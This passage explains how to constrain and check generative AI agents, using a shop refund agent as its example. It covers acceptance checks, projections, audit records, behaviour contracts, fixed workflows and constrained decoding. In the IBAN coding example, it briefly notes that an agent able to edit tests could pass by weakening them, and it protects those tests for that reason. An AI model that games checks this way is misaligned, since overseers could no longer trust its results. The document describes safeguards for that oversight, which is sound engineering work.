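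A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. It would put all its probability on a response that the training distribution never gives, so δ would be 1 and the bound would fall below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of answers that responds "I don't know" to all other questions and is never wrong. Later training can also move a model away from calibration and towards abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, adds that no model will answer everything correctly, because some questions have no available answer.

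For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the paper derives a more concrete bound. If s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, then with at least 99% probability

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The share s matters because the facts that appear once indicate how many never appeared. If 20% of birthdays appear once among 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated base model should be wrong at least 18% of the time. The bound says nothing about facts that appear repeatedly, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get those wrong.

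*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the forerunner of this work, noted that a model which gives every string some probability must sometimes produce a falsehood. The later bounds quantify how often this happens. They show that even a perfectly clean set of examples cannot replace a rule. They take the division into valid texts and errors as given, so they do not show that "helpful" is impossible to define. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* argues that filtering also has limits, since for some models no efficient filter can catch every prompt that leads to harmful output.

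### Tasks with complete specifications

Some tasks, such as sorting, arithmetic and formal proof, do have complete specifications. A sorted list of order numbers must meet only two conditions: the numbers must not decrease, and they must be exactly the numbers in the original list. Without the second condition, a program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1 and pass. In a formal proof, each line must follow from earlier lines by stated rules, so a program can check the whole proof. A theorem may have endless proofs, but a mathematician who only wants to know whether it is true can accept any of them.

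These examples show that a generative model's acceptable outputs can sometimes be specified. But they don't help the shop much. It can sort and do arithmetic with ordinary code, without a model. Proofs are a better use for a model, because they can be very hard to find but easy to check. Even then, the specification covers only correctness, so a flawless proof can establish the wrong thing if whoever translated the theorem into formal language made a mistake.

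Even a complete specification does not ensure that a model meets it. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Other models gave answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1, which a one-line program can find. The models were working with tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

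Most tasks are somewhere in between, with some requirements that a program can check completely and others that need judgement.

| Task | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Add up a customer's refunds | The whole answer | Nothing |
| Prove a formal statement | Whether every step follows | Whether the statement means what was intended |
| Repair a program | Whether its tests pass | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |
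| Summarise the refund policy | Length and quoted figures | Whether an omission misleads |
| Apologise for a cracked kettle | The refund amount and any banned phrases | Tact |
| Draw a kettle for an advertisement | Image size and file format | Whether the picture appeals |

How fully people can specify an acceptable output in advance can differ between parts of a single job. Finding a good measurement can let them specify more. Weisz and colleagues mention CogMol, an experimental system that proposes molecules for new drugs. A simulator calculates each molecule's weight, solubility in water and toxicity, so chemists can set limits on those properties without knowing which molecule they are looking for. A molecule that meets the limits may still not work as a treatment.

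### When variation is the product

A complete specification would defeat the purpose of some tasks. Someone who asks for ten slogans for a kettle wants ten different ones, and may not know what they like until they see them. *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2023) calls this variability a "core strength", although it breaks the common software design principle that a system should respond consistently to the same input.

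A year later, Weisz and colleagues published a fuller set of principles, which distinguishes between optimising, where a user wants one result that meets certain criteria, and exploring, where a user wants to see what is possible. For both, the paper recommends producing several outputs, keeping a history of them, letting users sort and label them, and pointing out how they differ. The image generator DreamStudio, for example, made four pictures per prompt by default and up to ten on request. It also let users set the random seed. Repeatability is useful even when a user wants variety, because someone who has found a good picture may want to make it again.

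Weisz and colleagues developed the principles at IBM. Eighteen practitioners there, nearly all designers, looked for examples of the principles in nine commercial products, and two product teams then applied the principles. This tested whether designers found them clear and relevant, but not whether users of the resulting products got better pictures or texts.

Later theory suggests that variety and correctness can conflict. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. When the agent explains the shop's refund policy, the shop can accept a narrow range because one accurate paragraph is enough. For slogans, it may prefer a wide range that includes some bad ones, because an employee can discard those before any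 customer sees them.

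## Letting the model vary between two fixed checkpoints

The shop cannot list every good apology, but it can decide what the agent starts from and what conditions a result must meet before anyone relies on it. The agent can take any route between those two points. Mandl and colleagues call this arrangement a Deterministic Envelope. The model remains nondeterministic, and only the rule for accepting its result is fixed.

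A run begins from a committed state, which consists of facts that the shop has already accepted. For the kettle, these are the order record, the complaint and the current refund policy. The agent then works in the "variation space", where it can call the model and its tools many times, write drafts and abandon them. Everything it produces there is working state, which no other part of the shop may use. At the end, an acceptance check compares the result with the acceptance conditions. A result that passes becomes the new committed state. If it fails, the old committed state stands. In symbols:

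s → B → G → s′

Here s and s′ are the committed states before and after the run, B is the variation space and G is the acceptance check. Its conditions can include tests, business rules, a required format or a person's approval.

Before the run, the designer fixes the conditions and the list of properties that matter, and records the prompt, model version, sampling settings, tools and permissions. None of these may change during the run. Otherwise the agent could adapt the test to its answer, or a developer could decide which faults count after seeing the result.

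### Projection and equivalence

To separate important differences from unimportant ones, Mandl and colleagues use a function π, called a projection, which keeps only the properties of a result that later steps use. Two results y and y′ are equivalent if

π(y) = π(y′)

The shop's projection might keep the order number, the refund amount and any promise made in the reply. Two differently worded apologies then have the same projection if both come with a $40 refund for the same order and make no further promises. If one came with a $400 refund, the projections would differ.

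The acceptance check looks only at the projection. If C stands for the acceptance conditions, then

G accepts y exactly when π(y) satisfies C

Two results can both pass without being equivalent. The shop's rule allows any refund up to the price paid, so refunds of $20 and $40 for the same kettle would both pass, though the difference would matter to the customer. The envelope guarantees that each refund is allowed, but not that every run gives the same one. Mandl and colleagues regard this as a question of robustness, not a failure of the check. A designer who wants the runs to agree can tighten the conditions, move part of the decision into ordinary code, compare several runs or add human review. For the kettle, the easiest remedy is to let code set the amount.

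A projection can keep too much or too little of a result. If it keeps the exact wording, harmless differences count as mismatches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites a study of 177 software repairs that reviewers judged correct. In 45 of them, the code differed from the developer's own repair, and some changed a different part of the program. A check that required an exact match with the developer's code would have rejected about a quarter of the correct repairs.

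*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured which differences between runs tend to matter for success. Six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, ten times each. Two final answers to the same task matched word for word less than 5% of the time. When a model used nearly the same sequence of tools in all ten runs of a task, 90.2% of those runs succeeded, compared with 61.2% otherwise. Differences in the values sent to the tools, such as the wording of a search, were not significantly related to success.

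These results suggest that a projection can usually ignore wording but should keep the choice of tools. They give less reason to ignore the values sent to those tools, which can include a refund amount. Yagubyan's scoring tested only a few key values in each task, so it could have missed harm from the others. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may vary less.

### A coding agent adds bank-account validation

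Mandl and colleagues illustrate the design with a coding agent that must add a check to a payment service. The written requirement is that the service must reject an invalid IBAN (international bank account number) with status code 422, a standard web reply for a request that a server understands but cannot process. The run starts from an accepted version of the code and of this requirement. The projection keeps test results, the service's interface, new dependencies (software libraries the code relies on), security findings and the locations of changed files. It ignores names, comments and the structure of the code.

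| Condition | How software checks it |
|---|---|
| 1. The service rejects invalid IBANs with code 422 | Runs the acceptance tests for this requirement |
| 2. Existing features still work | Runs the existing regression tests |
| 3. The change adds no unapproved library | Compares new libraries with an approved list |
| 4. The public interface stays the same | Compares descriptions generated from the code |
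| 5. The change adds no security finding of medium or higher severity | Compares a scan of the code with an earlier scan |
| 6. All changes are inside the payments folder | Compares file locations with the permitted folder |
| 7. The acceptance tests are unchanged | Compares the protected test files with the originals |

The seventh condition exists because an agent that could edit the tests could pass by weakening them. For the same reason, the agent has restricted access to the tests, the settings of the automated test system and the list of approved libraries.

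Mandl and colleagues then imagine three runs from the same starting state. In the first, the agent writes the validation code itself, and its change meets all seven conditions and is accepted. In the second, it uses an outside library to validate IBANs. The code may work, but the library is not on the approved list, so the change fails the third condition and is never committed. In the third, the agent writes differently structured code that meets every condition and has the same projection as the first. The first and third changes are therefore equivalent, and the process can use either.

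Neither the requirement nor the tests mention IBANs typed in lowercase letters, so one accepted change might allow them and another might reject them. Only one change becomes part of the service, so the service will treat all customers alike, but whether it allows lowercase letters will depend on chance. If the projection had included the handling of lowercase letters, both changes could still have passed, but comparing them would have revealed the difference. Mandl and colleagues respond that if the behaviour matters, someone must refine the requirement and add a condition for later changes. This doesn't correct a change already accepted, and it depends on somebody noticing the omission.

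### Where the boundaries belong

Most checks would be wasted if a designer put one after every model call, because differences cannot affect anything else while they stay in working state. Mandl and colleagues place a boundary at the point where a difference could start to have an effect, since a later check may come too late. That point comes when later steps will rely on the result or when the agent is about to change something outside the variation space.

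The refund agent can look up orders and write drafts within a single variation space. It cannot also issue the refund there, because the shop has no way to reverse the payment if the final check fails. The shop can instead divide the job into two envelopes. In the first, the agent proposes an order number and an amount, and the shop pays only after the check accepts them. The completed refund then becomes the starting state of the second envelope, in which the agent writes the reply and a check confirms that it states the right amount:

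s₀ → B₁ → G₁ → s₁ → B₂ → G₂ → s₂

The state s₁ is a checkpoint. If the reply fails its check, the shop can repeat the second part without issuing the refund again, whereas an agent that restarted the whole job might pay the customer twice. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) gives a rule for reusing earlier work in such a chain. The system must either replay a step's stored result exactly or show that something the step depended on has changed and recompute the step. For example, if an employee corrects the order record, the software should not reuse a draft based on the old record.

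The checkpoints protect later steps only if those steps have no access to unaccepted work. For example, if the shop's warehouse software could read the agent's first draft, it might ship a replacement kettle before the check rejected that draft.

Short stretches of work between checks limit how far an error can spread but require more checks, while long ones give the agent more freedom and depend more heavily on the check at the end. According to Mandl and colleagues, the length should depend on how easily someone can check the result and reverse its effects. Among coding tools, Claude Code can intercept individual actions, whereas GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate branch of the code with restricted network access. Copilot cannot approve or merge its own changes, so the main check comes when someone reviews the whole proposal.

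### What the record of a run must hold

Months later, an auditor may ask why the shop paid $40 for a kettle. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) calls running the agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction", so the auditor needs a record made during the original run.

In Mandl and colleagues' design, the record of an accepted run has four main parts:

R = (s, τ, g, s′)

The committed states s and s′ are the same as before. The path τ includes the tool calls and intermediate results that mattered, and g contains the results of the checks. The record also includes the acceptance conditions in force and the prompt, model version, settings and permissions. For the kettle, it would show that the lookup returned a price of $40 and a delivery nine days earlier, that the request met both limits and that the shop then made the payment.

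*Faramesh* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, offers a stricter test. A record is complete if someone can use it to re-evaluate the decision and verify that nobody has tampered with the record, without access to the model or any live system. The shop could also use such records to find out how last month's refund requests would have been decided under a proposed new policy.

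A developer who wants to step through a whole run also needs the model's responses. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores every response from the model and the tools, then reuses them during a replay. This makes the replay repeatable even though the model is not, and the main drawback is the disk space it uses. If a developer edits a prompt, its stored response no longer applies, so by default the software calls the model again.

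Ordinary logs are weak evidence because anyone with access can edit them, so Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric, an open-source recorder, signs and timestamps its records. But by default, an error inside the recorder doesn't stop the agent, so a run may finish with part of its record missing. That default is sensible when the agent is drafting slogans, but for refunds the shop might prefer to withhold payment until it has a complete record.

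### O'Neill's four components

O'Neill divides a similar system into four components. The generative model, or "probabilistic engine", only makes proposals. A "model encapsulator", which is ordinary software, checks each proposal and requests another if necessary. A "state registry" holds the committed state in a database or document store, and a "deterministic orchestrator" runs the rest of the workflow. Only the encapsulator communicates with the model, so the model has no direct access to the database. In Mandl and colleagues' terms, the encapsulator contains the variation space and the acceptance check, and the registry holds the states before and after the variation.

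O'Neill's design is meant to prevent two mistakes that O'Neill considers common. The first is sending data through a model when ordinary code could process it, which is slower and introduces errors that nobody can trace. The second is relying on the conversation to store values. A program variable set to 5 stays 5 until code changes it or it goes out of scope, but a "5" in a long prompt is only text, and the model may generate a different, plausible number instead. The shop's software should therefore read the kettle's price from the order record each time, even if the price appeared twenty messages earlier.

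O'Neill's example design repairs data feeds whose format has changed. The model writes a parser, a small program that extracts the required fields, rather than converting the data itself. The encapsulator runs the parser on sample data in an isolated environment. If the parser runs without errors, a second check compares the extracted data with the documentation. Failures at either stage count towards a fixed limit, such as three attempts. When the agent reaches the limit, the orchestrator stops it and saves the failed attempts and error messages in an audit ledger for engineers to examine. When a parser passes both checks, the orchestrator submits it as a proposed code change.

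The comparison with the documentation is the weaker check because the model that wrote the parser also judges its output. The software clears the earlier conversation first, but the model could still misread an ambiguous sentence the same way twice. This is awkward for a design that explicitly rejects the assumption that models can reliably find their own errors by reflection. The documentation gives the model something external to compare against, but Mandl and colleagues ask for evidence that someone can produce or check independently of the model.

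### Song's behaviour contract

Design by Contract, a method from the 1980s, gives each part of a program written conditions that must hold before and after it runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the idea to agents with a formal framework that enforces such conditions during a run. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) concentrates on how an organisation writes, tests and maintains a contract. Song's contract has five parts, which the shop might fill in as follows.

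| Part | What it states | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Required authority and evidence | The customer placed the order, and its record is available |
| Input | The request that starts the work | A complaint about a damaged item |
| Acceptable outcomes | Every kind of result that would do | A valid refund, a justified refusal or referral to an employee |
| Verdict | How to grade a run | Code compares amounts, and a model grades the tone |
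| Operating envelope | Limits and absolute prohibitions | At most ten tool calls, and no disclosure of other customers' data |

The contract can define a class of acceptable outcomes instead of a single right answer. Song gives the example of a program that divides a demand for 1,300 kilowatts between two data centres, one with 1,000 kilowatts available and the other with 500. The first can supply any whole number of kilowatts from 800 to 1,000, so there are 201 valid divisions. Song's test checks that the two amounts add up to 1,300 and that neither exceeds its limit, rather than comparing the answer with a preferred division.

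A verdict can be pass, fail or indeterminate. Indeterminate means that a grader could not reach a conclusion, and it counts as a failure for rules about safety or abstaining. The verdict covers the whole run, whereas Mandl and colleagues' acceptance check covers a projection of the result. If the agent opened another customer's order on the way to a correct refund, the refund could pass a check of only the order number and amount, but the run would fail a contract that prohibited the lookup.

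Each rule in the contract has a permanent number. Tests, tool settings and logs refer to rules by these numbers, but the contract never refers to the tests, settings or logs. An engineer can therefore rename a tool or replace the model without rewriting the contract, then run the tests to see whether the agent breaks any rule. Song considers this the main benefit, since changes to models, policies and data sources usually come from outside the team that maintains the agent. The contract also sets numerical targets that a new version must meet before release.

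### Missing evidence and verified negatives

Before paying a refund, the shop's code should look up earlier refunds for the same kettle. If that lookup times out, a poorly written program may treat the missing answer as "no earlier refunds" and pay again. The acceptance check would work as written and still allow the mistake, because it received an unverified count of zero.

Song's contract prevents this by giving every required piece of evidence one of four statuses: "resolved" if the lookup returned a value, "empty match" if it worked but found nothing, "lookup error" if it failed, and "stale" if the information is too old. When required evidence is unresolved, the agent must abstain or escalate and state what is missing, and it may not fill the gap with zero or "no".

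Song tested the rule on the power-allocation program, using ordinary code without a language model. Demand was 600 kilowatts, one data centre had 400 available, and the other's record was missing. A program that used the common shortcut of replacing missing values with zero reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version that followed the contract reported insufficient evidence and named the data centre whose record was missing. A second test changed only the missing record, replacing it with a verified capacity of zero, and both programs correctly reported the 200-kilowatt shortage.

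An empty match is harder to interpret than a failed lookup. Finding no damage report is good evidence that the kettle arrived intact if the shop's delivery company records every damaged parcel, but very weak evidence if drivers report only some damage. Song therefore lets the contract state whether an empty match counts as a negative for each source, after someone has examined how complete the real records are.

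*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) builds a similar requirement into an acceptance check for calculations based on tool results. The check accepts an answer only if every required item is present and has a valid record. The record must come from the same task, show that the tool call succeeded, and match the right entity and dates. The software then repeats the permitted calculation and compares the answers. This catches missing evidence and faulty arithmetic, but the guarantee holds only if the written requirements are right and the software reads the tools' results correctly.

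### Untested designs and unwritten conditions

Nobody has yet shown that a Deterministic Envelope improves a real process. Mandl and colleagues describe their work as conceptual, and no agent carried out the three bank-account runs. O'Neill reports no trial of the parser-writing agent. Song's power-allocation test used no language model, and a second example, about moderating product reviews, uses numbers invented for illustration. The basic guarantee, like that of the shop's refund limits, comes from the code and doesn't depend on an experiment. Researchers don't yet know whether designers can choose the right conditions or whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Mandl and colleagues propose studying how to derive projections from requirements, how the placement of boundaries affects results, and whether their guidelines help real projects.

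A set of conditions can miss many problems. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents without knowing who had written each one. METR estimates that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the automated tests. This estimate allows for the reviewers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that projects had adopted. Some rejections concerned style, but others involved changes that broke other code or did not fix the problem.

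The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to criticism, so current agents with feedback may do better. But an envelope that required only passing those tests would have committed many changes the maintainers did not want. Mandl and colleagues allow human approval as an extra condition, but concede that when checking a result is as hard as producing it, the acceptance check amounts to human judgement. The agent is then an assistant and saves less work.

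*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (Castle and Rubeck, 2026) describes a procedure for adding missing conditions as people discover the gaps. When an expert rejects a result that seemed acceptable, someone with authority approves both the corrected result and the general rule behind it. A coding agent then revises the written rules and the program. Before anyone considers another case, the program must reproduce the approved results, and a person or a capable model must confirm that its output follows the revised rules.

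Castle and Rubeck tried the procedure on an artificial application with GPT-5.4-mini, and 8 of the 14 cases revealed a missing or mistaken rule. A program rebuilt from the revised rules then passed 17 of 21 cases kept back for testing, compared with 14 for a version developed by replaying the examples alone. This was a single run with one model, so the three-case difference only weakly suggests that writing down the general rule helps. Somebody also had to recognise each error first. Song proposes a related way to find gaps by comparing every production run with the contract and asking experts to examine groups of unfamiliar requests.

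Writing all these conditions takes time, especially for the people who understand the work. Mandl and colleagues reply that designers need not specify the whole result and can reuse many existing controls. In the bank-account example, conditions 2 to 6 could already be part of a company's development process, so the company would only need to add the acceptance tests and protect them. That argument is convincing for regulated software, where such controls are common, but a small company may have no written rules to reuse. For a team starting from nothing, Song recommends writing one contract for a single consequential decision, with about 8 to 20 test situations, and advises against building a larger system until that contract has caught a real problem.

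## Fixing the order of steps and the form of each output

An acceptance check tests the result but lets the agent choose its steps. A designer can also fix some of those steps. The shop could write code that always looks up the order first and calls the model only to judge the complaint and word the reply. It could also restrict the form of the model's answers, requiring each judgement to be one of a few permitted words instead of a paragraph. Either restriction makes the system more predictable but also removes choices that a capable model might have made well.

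### Free loops and fixed workflows

In a free agent loop, the model chooses every step, including which tool to call and when to stop. In a fixed workflow, developers set the order of steps, the branches and the retry rules before the run. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the model then decides only what happens within its current step.

For the kettle, a fixed workflow might look up the order and any earlier refunds, then ask the model whether the complaint describes damage. If the model answers "yes", code calculates the refund and passes it to the acceptance check. If it answers "unclear", code sends the case to an employee. The model writes the reply at the end. It cannot skip the lookup of earlier refunds, because the workflow always runs that step first.

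Most agent software uses the free loop, which *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a "category error". Its example is a system that must fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A model that runs the loop itself may fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop early. A three-line loop in ordinary code visits each page exactly once, and the model only has to write the summaries. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it would still draw every decision from a probability distribution. A model that gets each decision right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a 50-decision run without a mistake only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

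This calculation is too pessimistic for many agents, because an agent that misses the fifth page may notice and go back. The loop is still more reliable, because it cannot miss a page, and an agent that misses one is not guaranteed to notice.

The free loop also makes the model read more, because the model needs the whole history at every step to work out what remains to be done. Its input therefore grows with the number of steps. Qi and colleagues let the program keep track of the tasks instead. Each call to the model receives the tasks that are still open and a short summary of each finished one, so the length of the input depends on how deeply the tasks are nested.

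A program can limit a loop without deciding what happens in each step. When a model explores code for security problems, for example, the program can set the maximum number of steps and the tests for stopping, while the model decides what to examine next. Qi and colleagues accept that brainstorming, or research with no known stages, may go better with the model in charge.

They tested the design on OSWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. Their agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and completed 86.8% of tasks in three of the benchmark's domains, with at most 15 steps per task. The public leaderboard gives 72.1% for the same model in an ordinary loop with up to 100 steps. The team did not run the ordinary loop itself, so the 14.7-point gap reflects every difference between the two systems, not only what chose the next step.

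### Rules in code and rules in prompts

Qiu, Ye and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) ran a closer comparison in *Blueprint First, Model Second*. In their system, an expert writes the whole procedure as a program, and the model handles bounded tasks inside it. They tested it mainly on TravelPlanner, in which an agent plans a trip that must satisfy the traveller's stated limits, such as a budget, and practical rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. The program removes restaurants already used from the list before the model chooses, so the model cannot repeat one.

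With Claude Sonnet 4, 35.56% of the system's plans met every requirement, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a group of agents that receive the rules as text, and 10.40% for a plain free loop. Fixing the order of steps helped only with the practical rules, which the program enforced in code. The program checked the traveller's own limits less thoroughly, and 38.89% of the system's plans satisfied all of them, slightly fewer than the 42.00% for ATLAS.

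To test whether the program won because its author knew the rules, Qiu and colleagues added the same rules to the rival agents' prompts and reran 100 tasks. The program scored 37.2 and the best rival 24.5, which suggests that enforcing a rule helps more than stating it.

The size of this effect is uncertain because some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper defines the score in this test as the average share of requirements met, but calculating it that way from the main results would give about 71 for the program and 64 for ATLAS. The paper also reports only 11 breaches of the practical rules in 1,000 plans, although its pass rates imply that about 46% of the plans broke at least one.

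The team also reports on two systems in daily use. One diagnoses Java programs that run out of memory, which involves copying a server's memory. Copying freezes the program, so the workflow blocks this step until the server has stopped receiving users' requests. After the team added this condition, the number of copies made on busy servers fell from about six a quarter to zero.

The other system sorts crash reports from a mobile app. When it cannot match a crash to a place in the source code, it passes the case to a person instead of letting the model guess. False reports fell from about 30% to 8%. These are a company's before-and-after figures, not results from controlled experiments. But when the engineers removed similar conditions as a test, the model invented a memory leak from an empty file. Qiu and colleagues say the structure "makes failures debuggable" because the program halts at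 a named step, but they do not think it makes the model more accurate.

Writing such programs took relatively little effort. The two diagnosis workflows have 332 and 290 lines of code, and a third, for leave requests, has 87. Of 53 workflows that staff wrote with a model's help, more than 90% passed their checks within five rounds of dialogue. The rest either needed a kind of branching or looping that the system did not yet support, or had contradictory business rules.

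### Programs that a model writes once

A designer can go further and remove the model from the run altogether. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies an approach in which the model writes a program from a description of the workflow, by filling in functions of 20 to 50 lines inside templates that engineers have already tested. Afterwards, only the program runs.

The new program must pass four checks before anyone uses it. Software scans it for security flaws, checks its syntax and types, runs it on test inputs in an isolated environment, and compares its outputs with known correct answers. If it fails a check, the model receives the error and tries again.

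| Design | What code decides | What the model decides during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Free loop | Which tools are available | Every step, and when to stop |
| Bounded loop | The maximum number of steps and the stopping tests | What to do at each step |
| Fixed workflow | Order, branches and stopping | Single judgements and wording |
| Compiled program | Everything | Nothing |

Trooskens and colleagues tried this on 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in which a system must turn a written request into the right function call. For 384 tasks, the model produced a program that passed all the checks. The other 16 programs ran without errors but gave wrong values, and only the comparison with known answers kept them from going into use.

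Writing a program costs more than answering one request, so the method pays only when the same program runs many times. The number of runs needed to break even is

n* = G / (r − c)

where G is the number of tokens needed to write the program, r is the number that a model would use on each request, and c is the number that the finished program uses. Here G was 9,600, r was 552 and c was zero, so the program paid for itself after about 17 requests. At 1,000 requests, it had used 57 times fewer tokens. It also answered in 4.5 milliseconds, compared with about two seconds for the model.

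The method did badly on material that needs reading. On 5,680 scanned invoices, a program that searched for fixed patterns extracted 20.3% of key fields correctly. A version that kept the fixed order but called the model to read each field reached 80.0%, the same as a model handling the invoices directly. It did somewhat better than the direct model on line items, at 80.4% against 74.5%.

Trooskens and colleagues conclude that full compilation suits workflows in which every step has a well-defined answer. They recommend narrow model calls when some steps need understanding, and free agents when the system has to discover the workflow as it goes. Several of the researchers work for XY.AI Labs, which develops such a system, and they tested only two kinds of task. By their rule, the shop could compile its refund calculation but would still need a model to read the complaint.

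*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes the same pattern for data analysis, developed independently and for a different reason. The model writes the analysis code without receiving the data, so confidential records never reach it.

### Repeatability in Dhage's experiment

Fixing the order of steps in code should make runs more similar. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested this and found mixed results, which reflected the measurement more than the agents' behavior.

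Dhage used two artificial tasks. In one, an agent estimated the expected losses on 12 loans, four of which had invalid data. In the other, it classified ten contract clauses by keyword. Both had the same four stages: load the data, validate it, compute or classify, and write a report. Two small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, attempted each task 100 times under each condition.

The first set of constraints fixed the order of the stages and allowed exactly one tool in each. Code also checked the form of every tool's result and stopped the run after a limited number of failed retries. Dhage measured exact repeatability, the share of runs whose complete record matched the most common record. Each record included a plan the model wrote before it started.

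| Task and model | No constraints | First constraints | With plan validation | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 | −14% |
| Contract, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 | −25% |
| Loans, Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 | +47% |
| Contract, Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 | +41% |

The last column compares plan validation to using no constraints. The first constraints clearly improved repeatability for Gemma on the loans, made it worse for both models on the contract, and made no clear difference for Qwen on the loans.

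Dhage examined the records and found that the order of the stages, the choice of tools and the final outputs were nearly always the same, with or without constraints. The wording of the plan varied. One run might produce "load_document" and another "Load Document", and the strict comparison counted them as different. The measure rose or fell depending on which phrasing happened to be common in a batch of 100 runs.

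Dhage then added plan validation. The model had to write its plan as a list that paired each stage with a tool, and code compared this list with the permitted sequence. If they did not match, the model could retry, twice by default, and no tool ran until the plan was valid. Exact repeatability rose to between 0.98 and 1.00. The paper's abstract gives 1.000 for all four combinations, but its results table shows 0.980 for Qwen on the loans, where the model twice failed to call a tool even after retries.

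These figures are less impressive than they look. Once a plan passed, the software recorded the standard list of stages and tools in place of the model's own words. This removes differences in wording from the measure by construction, as Dhage acknowledges, so a rise from 0.38 to 1.00 does not show that the agent behaved more consistently. The order was also already fixed and each stage allowed one tool, so only one plan could be valid. Success rates were at least 97% before plan validation and had little room to improve. Mandl and colleagues' projection, which keeps only the properties that later steps use, would have excluded the wording from the start.

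All four combinations used 15 to 17% fewer tokens than unconstrained agents, but the effect on speed depended on the model. Qwen became faster, while Gemma became much slower, perhaps because it needed more attempts to write a valid plan. Dhage did not count these attempts. (The abstract's smaller figure for Gemma, a slowdown of 15 to 24%, is relative to the first set of constraints.) Validating a plan should be more useful when a task has several acceptable routes and some dangerous ones, but Dhage did not test this because each task had a single route.

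### How constrained decoding works

A fixed order of steps helps only if code can read what the model returns. A program that expects "yes", "no" or "unclear" cannot use a paragraph. Developers often ask for JSON, a text format that labels each value with a name, but a model may leave out a bracket or add an introduction, and either can prevent the program from reading the output.

Constrained decoding prevents this. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules that defines every legal output. Before each token, software works out which tokens could continue a legal output. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the remainder so that it adds up to 1. In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, simplified here,

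P_C(s_t) = P(s_t) / Z_t if the grammar allows the token s_t, and 0 if it does not

P is the model's own probability for the token at position t, and Z_t is the total probability of the tokens that the grammar allows there.

Suppose the shop accepts only two decisions, "refund full" and "refer", where the second sends the case to an employee. A customer reports that the kettle works but has a scratched lid. The model has three candidates for its first token:

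| First token | Model's probability | Legal? | Probability after the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.54 | Yes | 0.60 |
| refer | 0.36 | Yes | 0.40 |
| Sorry | 0.10 | No | 0 |

Z is 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.90, and dividing each legal token's probability by Z gives the last column. So far the constraint has only ruled out an apology, and the ratio between the two legal tokens is unchanged.

For a scratched lid, the model gives "half" a probability of 0.9 after "refund" and "full" only 0.1. The shop's grammar doesn't allow half refunds, so the software removes "half", and the probability of "full" rises to 1. Since "refund" has a probability of 0.6, the customer now has a 60% chance of a full refund, even though the model gave "half" a much higher probability.

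Without the constraint, the model would have written "refund full" with a probability of 0.54 × 0.1 = 0.054 and "refer" with a probability of 0.36. Of these two legal answers, it preferred "refer" by almost seven to one. The constraint reversed that preference, because it ruled out "half" only after the model had already chosen "refund". For a complete answer Y of T tokens, the formula is

P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

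The divisor is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "refund full" but 0.9 for "refer", so "refund full" becomes about 11 times as probable and "refer" only about 1.1 times. Dividing both original probabilities by their total, 0.414, would preserve the model's relative probabilities and give "refund full" a probability of 13%. The shop could avoid the problem by allowing "refund half" and having code send that answer to an employee.

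Nguyen and colleagues use the same formula to prove that constrained decoding cannot make a correct answer less probable, as long as the grammar allows that answer and the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same. No Z is greater than 1, so dividing by them cannot lower a probability. In the example, if "refer" is correct, the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.36 to 0.40.

But the probability of an undeserved full refund rises from 0.054 to 0.60. In the proof, an illegal answer and a wrong one are equally bad, but for the shop they are very different. Code can catch "refund half" and refer it to a person, but it would pay an undeserved full refund.

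### Validity and speed

Constrained decoding works for simple formats. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that 84.5% of Qwen3-8B's tool calls had a valid form without a constraint and 100% with one. Two other models produced only valid calls even without one. The method also works for formats other than JSON. Trooskens and colleagues cite a 2025 system that applied a programming language's type rules while a model wrote code, which cut compilation errors by more than half.

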